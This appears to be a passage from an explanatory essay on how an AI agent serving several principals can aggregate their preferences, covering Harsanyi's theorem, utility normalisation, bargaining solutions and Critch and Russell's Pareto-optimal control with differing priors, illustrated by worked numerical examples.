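They illustrate this with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The agent maximizes the product of the two expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility of 7 and the product is 49.

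Person 1 wins the toss. If the agent now reapplies the product rule, dividing the money equally scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving it all to person 2 scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the agent abandons the plan and gives person 2 the money. An agent that always reapplies the rule after the toss gives each person an expected utility of 6.5, which is less than they would get under the original plan.

An agent that remembers the toss maximizes u₁·u₂ + 12·u₁ + 2·u₂ instead. The extra terms come from what each person would have received if the coin had landed the other way. Equal division now scores 172 and giving person 2 all the money scores 156, so the agent keeps to the plan.

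Such an agent's choices depend on something that can no longer happen, which many decision theorists consider irrational. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), however, argues that if an agent values some prospects in their own right, and not only for the outcomes they may lead to, its behaviour in sequences of choices does not show that it is irrational. Its principals may still care more about the difference between 7 and 6.5 than about whether the agent is rational.

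Commenters on the LessWrong post discussed a different solution, using the example of one agent that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning, so neither would agree to build an AI that was certain to serve the other. They could instead toss a coin and build a vNM agent that serves the winner. Once built, that agent would not choose to toss again. A critic objected that this AI does not represent the pair's joint preferences, because the two had to choose the fair compromise themselves before building it.

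### Principals who cannot rank everything

The completeness axiom is also open to doubt. Ruth may be unable to say if she would rather rent out the house or toss a coin to decide whether to sell it. Danan and colleagues add that even if she has a complete ranking, others may know only part of it.

Each principal can have a set of utility functions instead of one. The principal likes one lottery at least as much as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions disagree, the principal doesn't rank the two lotteries. These preferences satisfy independence, transitivity and a slightly stronger form of continuity.

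The agent may also have a set of utility functions. Suppose it likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever every principal does. Then, given a technical condition, each of its functions is a constant plus a nonnegatively weighted sum of one function from each principal's set. If we assume only Pareto indifference, meaning that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every principal is, the sum may contain two functions from the same principal, one added and one subtracted.

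An agent can therefore leave the weights partly open, even when its principals have complete preferences. In the earlier example with four outcomes, A was worth 10 to principal 1 and 0 to principal 2, C was worth 6 to each, and D was worth 5 to each. Suppose the agent considers every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 for principal 1 and gives the rest to principal 2. C always scores 6 and D scores 5, so the agent prefers C to D. But A scores anywhere from 3 to 7, so the agent does not rank A against C. If it allows every weight from 0 to 1, it ranks two options only when the principals agree on their order.

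The agent can also have a complete ranking when its principals do not. It might use one of Ruth's possible utility functions throughout, but it would then be settling questions she has left open. If it leaves its ranking incomplete instead, the theorem does not determine what it should do when it must choose between options it cannot rank.

### Doing without expected utility

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) drops completeness, continuity and independence for both the individuals and the group. It starts from a single ranking of prospects that applies to everyone. A prospect is a probability distribution over how well off one person might be, so this ranking already contains comparisons between people.

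For a fixed population, three axioms related to Pareto and impartiality determine how to rank lotteries for the group. The resulting rule works like a veil of ignorance, ranking lotteries by the prospect each gives to someone with an equal chance of being any member of the group. This amounts to adding up everyone's utilities if the ranking of prospects follows expected utility. Otherwise, the rule can produce rankings that philosophers usually regard as egalitarian.

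Even so, the rule does not favour Diamond's toss. Someone equally likely to be either sister has an even chance of getting the ring whether the agent gives it to Ruth outright or tosses a coin. The prospects are identical, so the agent must be indifferent between them under any theory of risk. To favour the toss, Diamond would therefore have to reject this form of impartiality as well as expected utility.

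McCarthy and colleagues also show that a strong enough unanimity condition nearly restores independence. Their condition, Full Pareto, extends strong Pareto to cases where some prospects cannot be ranked. Together with one of their three axioms, it implies that the group's ranking follows expected total utility, though the utilities may be more complicated than ordinary numbers.

McCarthy and colleagues' approach requires a common standard for comparing people's prospects, which principals with conflicting values may not have. They acknowledge that Harsanyi's weighted-sum theorem can still apply without that standard, because it does not assume such comparisons.

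### Letting the available options matter

An agent might also rank two options differently depending on what else is available. Peitler and Schlag approach this possibility through the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They keep the vNM axioms and strong Pareto, add the condition that the principals' identities do not matter, and consider relaxing one of two others:

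- Menu independence: removing an option does not change how the agent ranks the rest.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the agent's ranking of the available options does not depend on the principals' preferences over unavailable ones.

No rule satisfies all of these conditions. But if we relax menu independence slightly, only one rule remains, provided there are enough possible outcomes. It rescales each principal's utilities so that the worst option on the menu is 0 and the best is 1, then adds them across principals. If we slightly relax the other condition instead, we get a similar rule that sets 0 and 1 by the worst and best of all possible outcomes, not just those on the menu.

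The two rules can disagree sharply. In an example by the economist David Pearce, one option gives four children 1,001 toys each and lets a fifth child die, while another gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. If the menu contains only these options, every child's utility is either 0 or 1, so the menu-based rule picks the extra toys by four to one. The other rule also covers possible outcomes in which one of the first four children dies. One toy hardly matters compared with a child's death, so this rule picks the cure.

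The menu-based rule is also easy to manipulate. Suppose option A gives two principals utilities of 10 and 0, while option C gives them 6 and 6. If the menu contains only A and C, they tie. Adding an option worth 0 to both principals makes C win by 1.6 to 1, while adding one worth 6 to the first and −6 to the second makes A win by 1.5 to 1. Whoever draws up the menu can therefore change the agent's choice by adding options the agent would not choose.

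Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based rule for bargaining and the other rule for public policy, where a series of yes-or-no decisions should be consistent. In one application of the policy rule, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Separate prices give students a consumer surplus (the benefit to buyers beyond what they pay) of $10,000 and adults $61,250. The single price gives students $2,500 and adults $80,000, which is a higher total. But on the rule's scale from 0 to 1, moving from separate prices to the single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' score only from 0.25 to about 0.33, so the rule favours separate prices if the groups are equally large.

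### Multiplying utilities

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, rejected independence in a 2022 series of posts on "geometric rationality". He proposed maximizing products of utilities instead of the sums that Harsanyi's theorem leads to. An agent that does this prefers Diamond's toss, because giving Ruth the ring outright scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼.

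The product rule also avoids the problem of choosing units. If we double all of Ruth's utilities, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. But the zero points still matter. The utilities (5, 5) have a product of 25, which beats the product of 20 for (10, 2). If we add 5 to each of principal 2's utilities, the products become 50 and 70, and the ranking reverses.

Epstein and Segal's main theorem gives the product some support when there are two principals. They replace independence with two weaker conditions. If the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it must also be indifferent between a one-third chance of the first and a one-third chance of the second, with the other lottery filling the remaining two thirds, and likewise for other probabilities. And if some principals prefer the first while others prefer the second, the agent must strictly prefer an even mixture to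 either. With strong Pareto and continuity, these conditions imply that the agent maximizes a quadratic function of the principals' expected utilities. For two principals with positive utilities, one family of such functions is

λ·(u₁² + u₂²) + 2·u₁·u₂, with 0 ≤ λ < 1.

At λ = 0, the agent ranks lotteries by the product. As λ approaches 1, the function approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which gives the same ranking as the sum. With three or more principals, the product is not quadratic and can violate the condition on mixtures.

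The product rule respects unanimous preferences within a single choice, but it can fail both principals over several choices. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave an example against an agent that maximizes the lower of two utilities, and the same example works here. There are three outcomes:

| Outcome | Principal 1 | Principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | 0 |

The agent is equally likely to face a choice between X and Y or between Y and Z. If it follows the product rule and cannot randomize, it picks Y in either case, and each principal's expected utility is 1. An agent that adds the utilities picks X from the first pair and Z from the second, so each principal's expected utility is 2.

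Randomizing helps the product rule, but not enough. The agent then takes X from the first pair with probability 1/3, which gives the principals 2/3 and 2. It takes Z from the second pair with probability 1/3, which gives them 2 and 2/3. Each principal gets 4/3 on average.

Each of these choices maximizes some weighted sum, by the Polytope Lemma. In the first, principal 1's weight is three times principal 2's, and in the second the reverse. The principals lose because the weights change. Suppose the agent raises the probability of X by 0.01 in the first choice and the probability of Z by 0.01 in the second. Each principal loses 0.01 in one choice and gains 0.03 in the other, so both are better off on average. Other agents without fixed weights can suffer the same loss. Peitler and Schlag's menu-based rule ranks the options equally in both choices, so an agent following it may pick Y each time.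 An agent that allows every weight from 0.2 to 0.8 may do the same, since it cannot rank the options in either choice.

The product rule can avoid the loss if the agent chooses a complete policy before it learns which pair it will face. Taking X from the first pair and Z from the second gives each principal an expected utility of 2, for a product of 4, which is the highest available. The agent must then keep to this policy even though either choice leaves one principal with nothing. An agent that does this acts like one that adds utilities with equal weights. So does Epstein and Segal's agent when it remembers the coin toss, because dividing the money equally also gives the higher sum, 14 against 13. When the agent plans this way, multiplying utilities only selects the weights, which the agent then applies to every choice the policy covers.

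## Who decides how much each principal counts?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the size of the weights open, so someone has to choose them. Simply making them equal doesn't work, because vNM utilities have no fixed unit.

Suppose an agent serves two principals and has three options:

| Option | Principal 1 | Principal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | 0.9 |

If both weights are 1, X scores 10, Y scores 1 and Z scores 4.9, so the agent picks X. Dividing principal 1's utilities by ten doesn't change that principal's preferences, but it makes X, Y and Z worth 1, 0 and 0.4 to principal 1. X and Y then score 1 each and Z scores 1.3, so the agent picks Z. Multiplying a principal's utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying that principal's weight by ten, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale of each principal's utilities.

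After rescaling, both principals' utilities run from 0 to 1. Let w be principal 1's share of the total weight on this scale. X scores w, Y scores 1 − w, and Z scores 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.5w. So X scores highest if w is above 0.6, Y if w is below 0.2, and Z if w is in between. Adding the original numbers is equivalent to setting w to 10/11, or about 0.91.

An axiom of impartiality doesn't settle how much each principal counts. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights from anonymity, the condition that swapping the principals' utilities leaves an outcome equally good. But their axioms take the utility functions and their units as given. If we apply anonymity to the original numbers, (10, 0) is as good as (0, 10), and the agent picks X. After rescaling, (1, 0) is as good as (0, 1), and the agent picks Z.

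### Do the utilities measure welfare?

We could try to set the scales by measuring how much each option benefits each principal, in a common unit of welfare. Harsanyi thought vNM utility measured welfare, so he believed his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen objected that vNM utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, and that nothing in the theorem connects them to how well people's lives go.

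The economist John Weymark later made the objection formal. His *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) traces it to the claim that vNM theory is ordinal. On this view, the theory starts with only a ranking of lotteries, and expected utility is just one convenient way to put numbers on that ranking.

Suppose each principal's welfare is the square of their utility on the scale from 0 to 1. Z then gives principal 1 a welfare of 0.16 and principal 2 a welfare of 0.81, a total of 0.97, while X and Y each have a total of 1. An agent that adds vNM utilities with equal weights ranks Z first, but one that adds welfare ranks it last. The rankings differ because these principals dislike risks to their welfare. Principal 1 is indifferent between Z and a lottery with a 40% chance of X and a 60% chance of Y, although the lottery gives them an expected welfare of 0.4 and Z gives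 them only 0.16. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, adding the vNM utilities of people who dislike such risks leads to prioritarianism, which gives extra importance to benefits for the worse off.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would have policymakers maximize a weighted sum of vNM utilities while refusing to call themselves utilitarians, which he considered a "camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, concedes that this reply misses Sen's point but defends Harsanyi in another way. Greaves argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another, just as it is unclear whether a box "twice the size" of another has sides twice as long or twice the volume. If so, Harsanyi was giving a vague word a precise meaning, not confusing vNM utility with well-being. This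 defence is weaker if there are other good ways to make the word precise, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several, such as counting the just-noticeable steps in pleasure between two outcomes.

In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead grant Sen a separate measure of welfare and prove that it must agree with vNM utility. They imagine an observer who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' vNM utilities.

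If one unit of welfare moves from one person to another, total welfare is unchanged, so the observer's utility is too. The first person's loss of weighted utility must therefore equal the second person's gain. This holds whatever level of welfare the first person started from, so a unit of welfare must be worth the same amount of utility to them at every level. Each person's vNM utility is therefore their welfare on a different scale. The proof also needs some technical assumptions, mainly that welfare varies continuously and that one person's welfare can change without the others'.

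In the example with squared utilities, where welfare differs from vNM utility, an agent that maximizes expected total welfare prefers a lottery with a 30% chance of X and a 70% chance of Y, which scores 1, to Z, which scores 0.97. But both principals prefer Z, because it gives them utilities of 0.4 and 0.9, while the lottery gives them expected utilities of only 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that must respect its principals' unanimous preferences therefore has a reason to add their vNM utilities, whether or not these measure welfare.

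None of this determines the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that their weights may be unequal, and Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorems support at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

### An equal chance of being either principal

In another argument, first published in 1953, Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of taking any person's place, including that person's tastes. The observer satisfies the vNM axioms and, when imagining being a particular person, ranks options as that person does. Harsanyi proved that such an observer ranks outcomes by a sum of people's utilities, and he argued that moral judgements should follow the observer's preferences.

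Gustafsson and Kowalczyk work through the proof and show that the observer has to place the top and bottom of each person's utility scale on a single common scale. The distance between those two points is that person's weight.

Suppose an observer thinks that principal 1 will live well under any option, while principal 2 badly needs to avoid X. The observer assigns these utilities:

| Option | Being principal 1 | Being principal 2 | Average |
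|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Z | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The observer prefers Y. Principal 1's scale spans 0.1 and principal 2's spans 0.8, so w is 1/9, even though the observer has an equal chance of being either principal. An observer who thought that principal 1 had more at stake could prefer X. The equal chance removes favouritism towards particular people, but the observer must already know how to compare their gains and losses.

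Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's aggregation theorem also presupposes such comparisons. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome thought it did, while Richard Jeffrey thought comparisons could be derived from it, given a social ranking that people judge to be fair. Harsanyi himself thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if they had made comparisons, just as a rational person facing uncertainty must act as if they had assigned probabilities. Similarly, an agent that sets w at 0.5 acts as if going from Y to X matters as much to principal 1 as going from X to Y matters to principal 2, even if nobody has compared the two.

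### Equal ranges and equal variance

Another approach is to give the principals equal influence without claiming to know who cares more. Relative utilitarianism does this by adding utilities on the scale from 0 to 1, as both of Peitler and Schlag's rules do. In the example, Z has the highest total, 1.3.

The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived relative utilitarianism in 1999 by weakening the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) explains why one of those conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is too strong. Suppose three options give two people utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (α, α), where α is between 0 and 1. Each person ranks the options in the same order whatever α is, so Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking to stay the same too. But it seems reasonable for the third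 option to come last when α is near 0 and first when it is near 1. Dhillon and Mertens's weaker condition allows this because it lets the group ignore people's preferences over an option only if everyone is indifferent between that option and one that remains.

Sen doubted that equal ranges were uniquely fair. We could just as well give each person's worst option a utility of 0 and scale their utilities so that they add up to 1 across all the options. In the example, w would then be about 0.58, and the agent would still pick Z.

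*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for giving every principal's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread around their average. The paper mostly discusses a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, so the theories take the place of the principals. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying.

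With equal ranges, the lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so Sophie must tell the truth. The second theory gains this influence because it puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale, while utilitarianism puts most options in the middle. Equal variance reduces the influence of such theories.

The paper gives two formal arguments for equal variance. The first treats a principal's utilities for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. If a principal is indifferent between all the options, their point lies on the line where all n numbers are equal, and they have no influence on the choice. We can therefore measure a principal's influence by the distance of their point from that line. The straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so equal influence requires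 equal variance. But if we measure distance by the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports equal ranges.

The second argument starts from complete uncertainty about how the weight is divided. It requires that a small increase in any principal's weight improve the expected result by the same amount, as that principal measures it. The paper proves that only equal variance meets this requirement.

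In the example, the standard deviation of the utilities, on the scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.41 for principal 1 and 0.45 for principal 2. Dividing each principal's utilities by their standard deviation gives scores of 2.43 for X, 2.22 for Y and 2.97 for Z. The agent again picks Z, and w is about 0.52.

| Rule | Principal 1's share of the weight (w) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the original numbers | 0.91 | X |
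| Sen's alternative | 0.58 | Z |
| Equal variance | 0.52 | Z |
| Equal ranges | 0.50 | Z |
| The observer described above | 0.11 | Y |

The variance depends on which options we count. Suppose we add three options that are each worth 0.4 to principal 1 and 0 to principal 2. Nobody has a reason to choose them, since Z is just as good for principal 1 and better for principal 2. But they spread out principal 2's utilities and bunch up principal 1's, which raises w to about 0.605, and X now beats Z by 3.42 to 3.37. The new options do not change the weights under the rule of equal ranges, though that rule can be manipulated by adding options that are better or worse than the existing ones, as the earlier menus showed.

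*Statistical normalization methods* proves that any such rule can produce cycles if it rescales utilities separately for each decision. The agent may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The paper therefore recommends a single scale for all decisions, based on the prior probability of facing each set of options. This prevents the cycles, but someone must supply the probabilities. If Ruth and Ines's agent is likely to face many decisions that matter a lot to Ruth but not to Ines, equal variance will shrink Ruth's utilities in every decision.

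Principals also do not always want an equal say. Suppose principal 1 owns 70% of a joint venture, and both owners agree that influence should be proportional to ownership. They can fix the units by giving both utility functions equal ranges, then set w at 0.7, and the agent will pick X.

### Bargaining from a fallback point

The principals could also negotiate. Each has a fallback, the utility they expect if negotiations fail. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the principals choose the lottery that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks.

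Suppose both fallbacks are 0 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the agent chooses Z with probability q and X otherwise, principal 1 expects 1 − 0.6·q and principal 2 expects 0.9·q. The product of these expected utilities is largest when q is 5/6, where the principals expect 0.5 and 0.75 and the product is 0.375. Choosing Z outright gives a product of 0.36. The original numbers lead to the same lottery because changing the units does not change how the products rank.

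Nash showed that this is the only solution that satisfies four conditions:

- The result is Pareto-optimal.
- If the principals' positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- The result does not depend on the units or zero points of the utility scales.
- Removing options that the principals would not have chosen makes no difference.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition in 1975. They required that adding options must not leave one principal worse off if it doesn't raise the most the other could hope for. Their solution gives each principal the same fraction of the largest gain that principal could hope for. In the example, each could hope for a gain of 1, so the agent should choose Z with probability 2/3 and X with probability 1/3. Each principal then expects 0.6.

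Neither solution requires anyone to compare the principals' welfare, but both depend heavily on the fallbacks. Suppose principal 1 could get 0.7 by walking away, while principal 2 would still get 0. Both solutions now choose X with probability 3/4 and Z with probability 1/4. Principal 1 expects 0.85 and principal 2 expects 0.225, although their utilities for X, Y and Z haven't changed. Bargaining lets the principals decide for themselves, but it favours whoever has the better fallback.

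Fallbacks also determine whether the principals will share an agent at all. Critch considers two countries that could build a powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each may build its own, and they may end up in an arms race that leaves less time to make the systems safe.

### What the weights leave out

Pareto optimality alone does little to protect a principal. If w is 1, the agent picks X and ignores principal 2, yet its choice is Pareto-optimal. Critch observes that two nations would be unlikely to agree to such a policy, so a satisfactory method of negotiation needs conditions beyond Pareto optimality.

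One such condition is that each principal should get at least their fallback, meaning what they could get alone. A weighted sum ignores fallbacks. With equal ranges, the agent picks Z, which is worth 0.4 to principal 1, so principal 1 would refuse to take part if they could get 0.7 alone. Principals may exaggerate their fallbacks to get a better deal, which is one of several ways to gain from misreporting.

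Even the right weights may not identify the result the principals agreed on. Nash's solution for fallbacks of 0 was a lottery that gave them 0.5 and 0.75. By the Polytope Lemma, this lottery maximizes some weighted sum, in this case the one with w = 0.6. But at that weight X, Z and every lottery between them all score 0.6. An agent given only the weights could therefore choose X outright and leave principal 2 with nothing. If w is slightly higher, the agent must choose X, and if it is slightly lower, the agent must choose Z, so no weights make the agreed lottery its only best choice.

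Critch describes this problem in terms of facets, the flat pieces of the boundary of the achievable points. Here the facet is the line segment from X, at (1, 0), to Z, at (0.4, 0.9). The weights can determine which facet the agent aims for but not where on it the agent stops. If principal 1's fallback is 0.7, only the half of the segment nearer to X is acceptable to both principals.

Critch suggests adjusting the principals' utility functions slightly to make the boundary curved, so that each set of weights picks out a single point. This seems unworkable when there are only finitely many policies to randomize over, because the achievable points form a polytope whatever utilities we assign to the outcomes. The boundary would curve only if the principals cared about the probabilities themselves, which vNM utilities cannot represent. A simpler solution is for the principals to agree on the lottery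 as well as the weights. The agent can then draw once at the start, with a 5/6 chance of Z and a 1/6 chance of X, and carry out the result.

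## What should one agent do for principals who disagree about the facts?

In an example by Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and they own a robot that will look at it and then divide it between them. The robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. A whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, half a cake is worth 20, and no cake is worth 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

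Cutting the cake in half gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, using his own probabilities, also expects 27. Both prefer this policy to half a cake each, although they know one of them will get nothing.

The policy appeals to both only because they disagree. If they agreed that the chance of red was p, Alice would expect 30·p and Bob would expect 30·(1 − p). These add up to 30, so they could not both be more than 20.

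The policy is in effect a bet on the cake's colour, and the winner gets the cake. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The bettors would not base any other important decision on the answer, but whoever pays out the money has to find it out. In Critch's earlier version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about the robot's sensors. She expects the cake to look red to the robot, and he expects it to look green. The result is the same, because the robot can act only on what it observes.

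### Why no fixed weights will do

Suppose the robot gives Alice's utility a fixed weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r, and maximizes the weighted sum once it has seen the cake. Neither utility depends on the colour, so the three options have the same scores whether the cake is red or green:

- The whole cake to Alice scores 30·r.
- Half each scores 20·r + 20·(1 − r) = 20.
- The whole cake to Bob scores 30·(1 − r).

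To carry out the bet, the robot must be willing to give Alice the whole cake when it is red. That requires 30·r to be at least 20, so r must be at least 2/3. The robot must also be willing to give Bob the whole cake when it is green, which requires r to be at most 1/3, so no r meets both conditions.

Every fixed weighting is worse than the bet for at least one of Alice and Bob. If r is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, each gets 20. If r is below 1/3 or above 2/3, one of them gets nothing. If r is exactly 2/3, giving Alice the whole cake and cutting it in half both score 20, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But it would never give Bob the whole cake, so Bob could not expect more than 20. Likewise, Alice could not expect more than 20 if r is exactly 1/3.

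Giving the robot its own prior about the colour does not help either, since it sees the colour before it chooses.

In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said this matters in practice because a plan that wastes a possible gain for one person may needlessly leave them below their fallback. Suppose Alice and Bob could each expect 23 from another arrangement. Both would accept a robot that carried out the bet, but no robot with fixed weights would be acceptable to both.

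### Two outlooks on one decision

Critch first derived the general rule for such cases in an early 2017 paper, and Critch and Russell presented it again in their joint paper. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives a shorter proof and adds an experiment with a simulated agent.

All three papers use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which an agent cannot see the state of the world directly. At each step, the agent receives an observation that depends on the current state. It then takes an action, and the world moves to a new state.

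Each principal has an outlook, which is a POMDP that contains both what they believe and what they want:

| Part of the outlook | Can the principals differ? |
|---|---|
| The agent's possible actions and observations | No |
| The number of steps | No |
| The possible states of the world | Yes |
| The probability of each starting state | Yes |
| The probability that an action leads from one state to another | Yes |
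| The probability of each observation in each state | Yes |
| The utility of each sequence of states | Yes |

Some parts of the two outlooks must match so that any policy for one is also a policy for the other. The principals can disagree about everything else, even about which states are possible. Their utilities apply to whole sequences of states and don't have to be sums of rewards for single steps. For example, a principal may want a house to be warm at the end only if it was never cold before then.

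Let h be the agent's history at some step, meaning all its observations so far and all its earlier actions. We need two quantities from each principal's outlook:

- Lⱼ(h) is the probability that principal j's prior gives to the observations in h, given the actions in h.
- Eⱼ[uⱼ | h, a] is the utility that principal j expects, after updating their own beliefs on h, if the agent now takes action a and then follows its policy.

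To calculate Lⱼ(h), we take each possible sequence of states, multiply the probabilities of its starting state, each observation, and each change of state given the agent's action, and then add up the products for all the sequences. The agent's policy does not appear in this calculation, so principals get credit only for predicting what the agent observes given its actions, not for predicting the actions themselves.

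### An imaginary coin flip

The Polytope Lemma holds even when priors differ, so a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes

w₁·E₁[u₁] + w₂·E₂[u₂]

for some weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. (If a weight is zero, maximizing the sum guarantees only weak Pareto optimality.)

This sum ranks whole policies before the agent has observed anything. To work out how the agent should choose at a particular step, after a particular history, Critch treats the weights as probabilities, as if someone flipped a biased coin before the first step. With probability w₁, the coin lands on side 1, the world works as principal 1 believes, and the agent's utility function is u₁. With probability w₂, it lands on side 2, the world works as principal 2 believes, and the agent's utility function is u₂. The coin's result applies to every step, and the agent never sees it.

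In this imaginary world, the agent has one prior and one utility function, and its expected utility from a policy is w₁·E₁[u₁] + w₂·E₂[u₂]. So a policy that is Pareto-optimal for two principals is optimal for a single agent that does not know which principal's outlook is true.

This construction uses the weights only once, when the coin lands. The formal definition in both 2017 papers mistakenly multiplies the probability of every observation by the weight again, so the probabilities of the possible observations add up to w₁ or w₂ instead of 1. Desai and colleagues define the mixture correctly. If the coin lands on side 1, every state, observation and utility comes from principal 1's outlook, and the weight is not applied again.

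Nobody has to believe that the coin exists. Critch calls it a fiction that ties facts to values, because the side it lands on determines both how the world works and what the agent ought to pursue. Critch also suggests that some people may reason this way without knowing it, and that they might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question as they updated towards one outlook. The proof does not depend on this psychological speculation.

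### How the weights change

In a single POMDP, a policy is optimal if, at every history, it takes an action with the highest expected utility given that history and what the policy will do later. This is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. We can find such a policy by working backwards from the last step.

At history h, the agent in the imaginary world still doesn't know how the coin landed. Its expected utility from an action a is therefore

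P(side 1 | h)·E₁[u₁ | h, a] + P(side 2 | h)·E₂[u₂ | h, a].

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each side. For side 1, it is

P(side 1 | h) = w₁·L₁(h) / (w₁·L₁(h) + w₂·L₂(h)).

The formula for side 2 has w₂·L₂(h) on top and the same denominator. Since the denominator does not depend on the action, we can drop it. The agent should therefore choose the action that maximizes

w₁·L₁(h)·E₁[u₁ | h, a] + w₂·L₂(h)·E₂[u₂ | h, a].

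Critch and Russell call this result the Pareto-optimal control theorem. They state that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it follows this rule at every history. The "only if" half can fail at histories the policy never reaches, because what the policy would do there affects nobody's expected utility. The same proof works for more than two principals if we replace the coin with a die that has one side for each principal.

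Principal 1's updated share of the weight is w₁·L₁(h) divided by the sum of w₁·L₁(h) and w₂·L₂(h). Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so their updated shares are 0.9 and 0.1. With these shares, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, half each scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so Alice gets it all. If the cake is green, the shares are reversed and Bob gets it all. The rule therefore produces the bet without any explicit provision for betting.

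Critch and Russell conclude that the agent must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It must also shift priority between the principals in proportion to how well their priors predicted the agent's observations.

Using each principal's own beliefs can change the agent's choice even if the agent observes nothing before it acts. In an earlier example, two principals each thought a coin toss had a 70% chance of going their way, but an agent with a single prior overruled them and picked outcome C, which it scored at 12. An agent that uses each principal's own beliefs scores the toss at 7 + 7 = 14 and picks it.

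*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, an older post on the mailing list SL4, gives a similar example in which two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Because their priors differ, each is 90% sure of a different combination. An AI that tries its own guess therefore expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the two merge into one AI that keeps these values and averages their priors, it cannot give either guess a probability above 50%. It then values a try at no more than 1.5, which is less than 2, so it keeps the money. By its own prior, each AI is worse off for having merged. An agent that kept the two outlooks separate could try both guesses.

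For the lesson about priority, it helps to look at the ratio of the updated weights:

(w₁·L₁(h)) / (w₂·L₂(h)) = (w₁/w₂) × (L₁(h)/L₂(h)).

Priority shifts only according to how well each principal predicted an observation relative to the other. A principal who predicted badly still gains priority if the other predicted worse, and an observation that both thought equally likely leaves their priorities unchanged.

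In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, while Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they appear, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is multiplied by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If they don't, it is multiplied by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Starting from equal weights, Alice's share of the total rises to about 82% if the Horsemen appear and falls to about 11% if they don't. Alice and Bob each expect, by their own probabilities, to end up with an average share of about 75%.

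Critch stresses that the shift follows from Pareto optimality, not from an extra assumption about what principals deserve. If the agent could still settle another bet that both principals would accept in advance, its policy is not yet Pareto-optimal.

If the principals share a prior, L₁(h) and L₂(h) are equal at every history, so we can drop them from the rule. The two expectations also use the same probabilities, and the agent maximizes

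E[w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ | h, a].

This is Harsanyi's weighted sum, and its weights never change.

If the principals have different priors but exactly the same utility function, the coin determines only how the world works, so the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian whose prior is the weighted average of theirs. For example, the two farm partners put the chance of a dry year at 90% and 30%. With equal weights, their manager initially puts it at 60% and expects 5.2 tonnes from either millet or maize.

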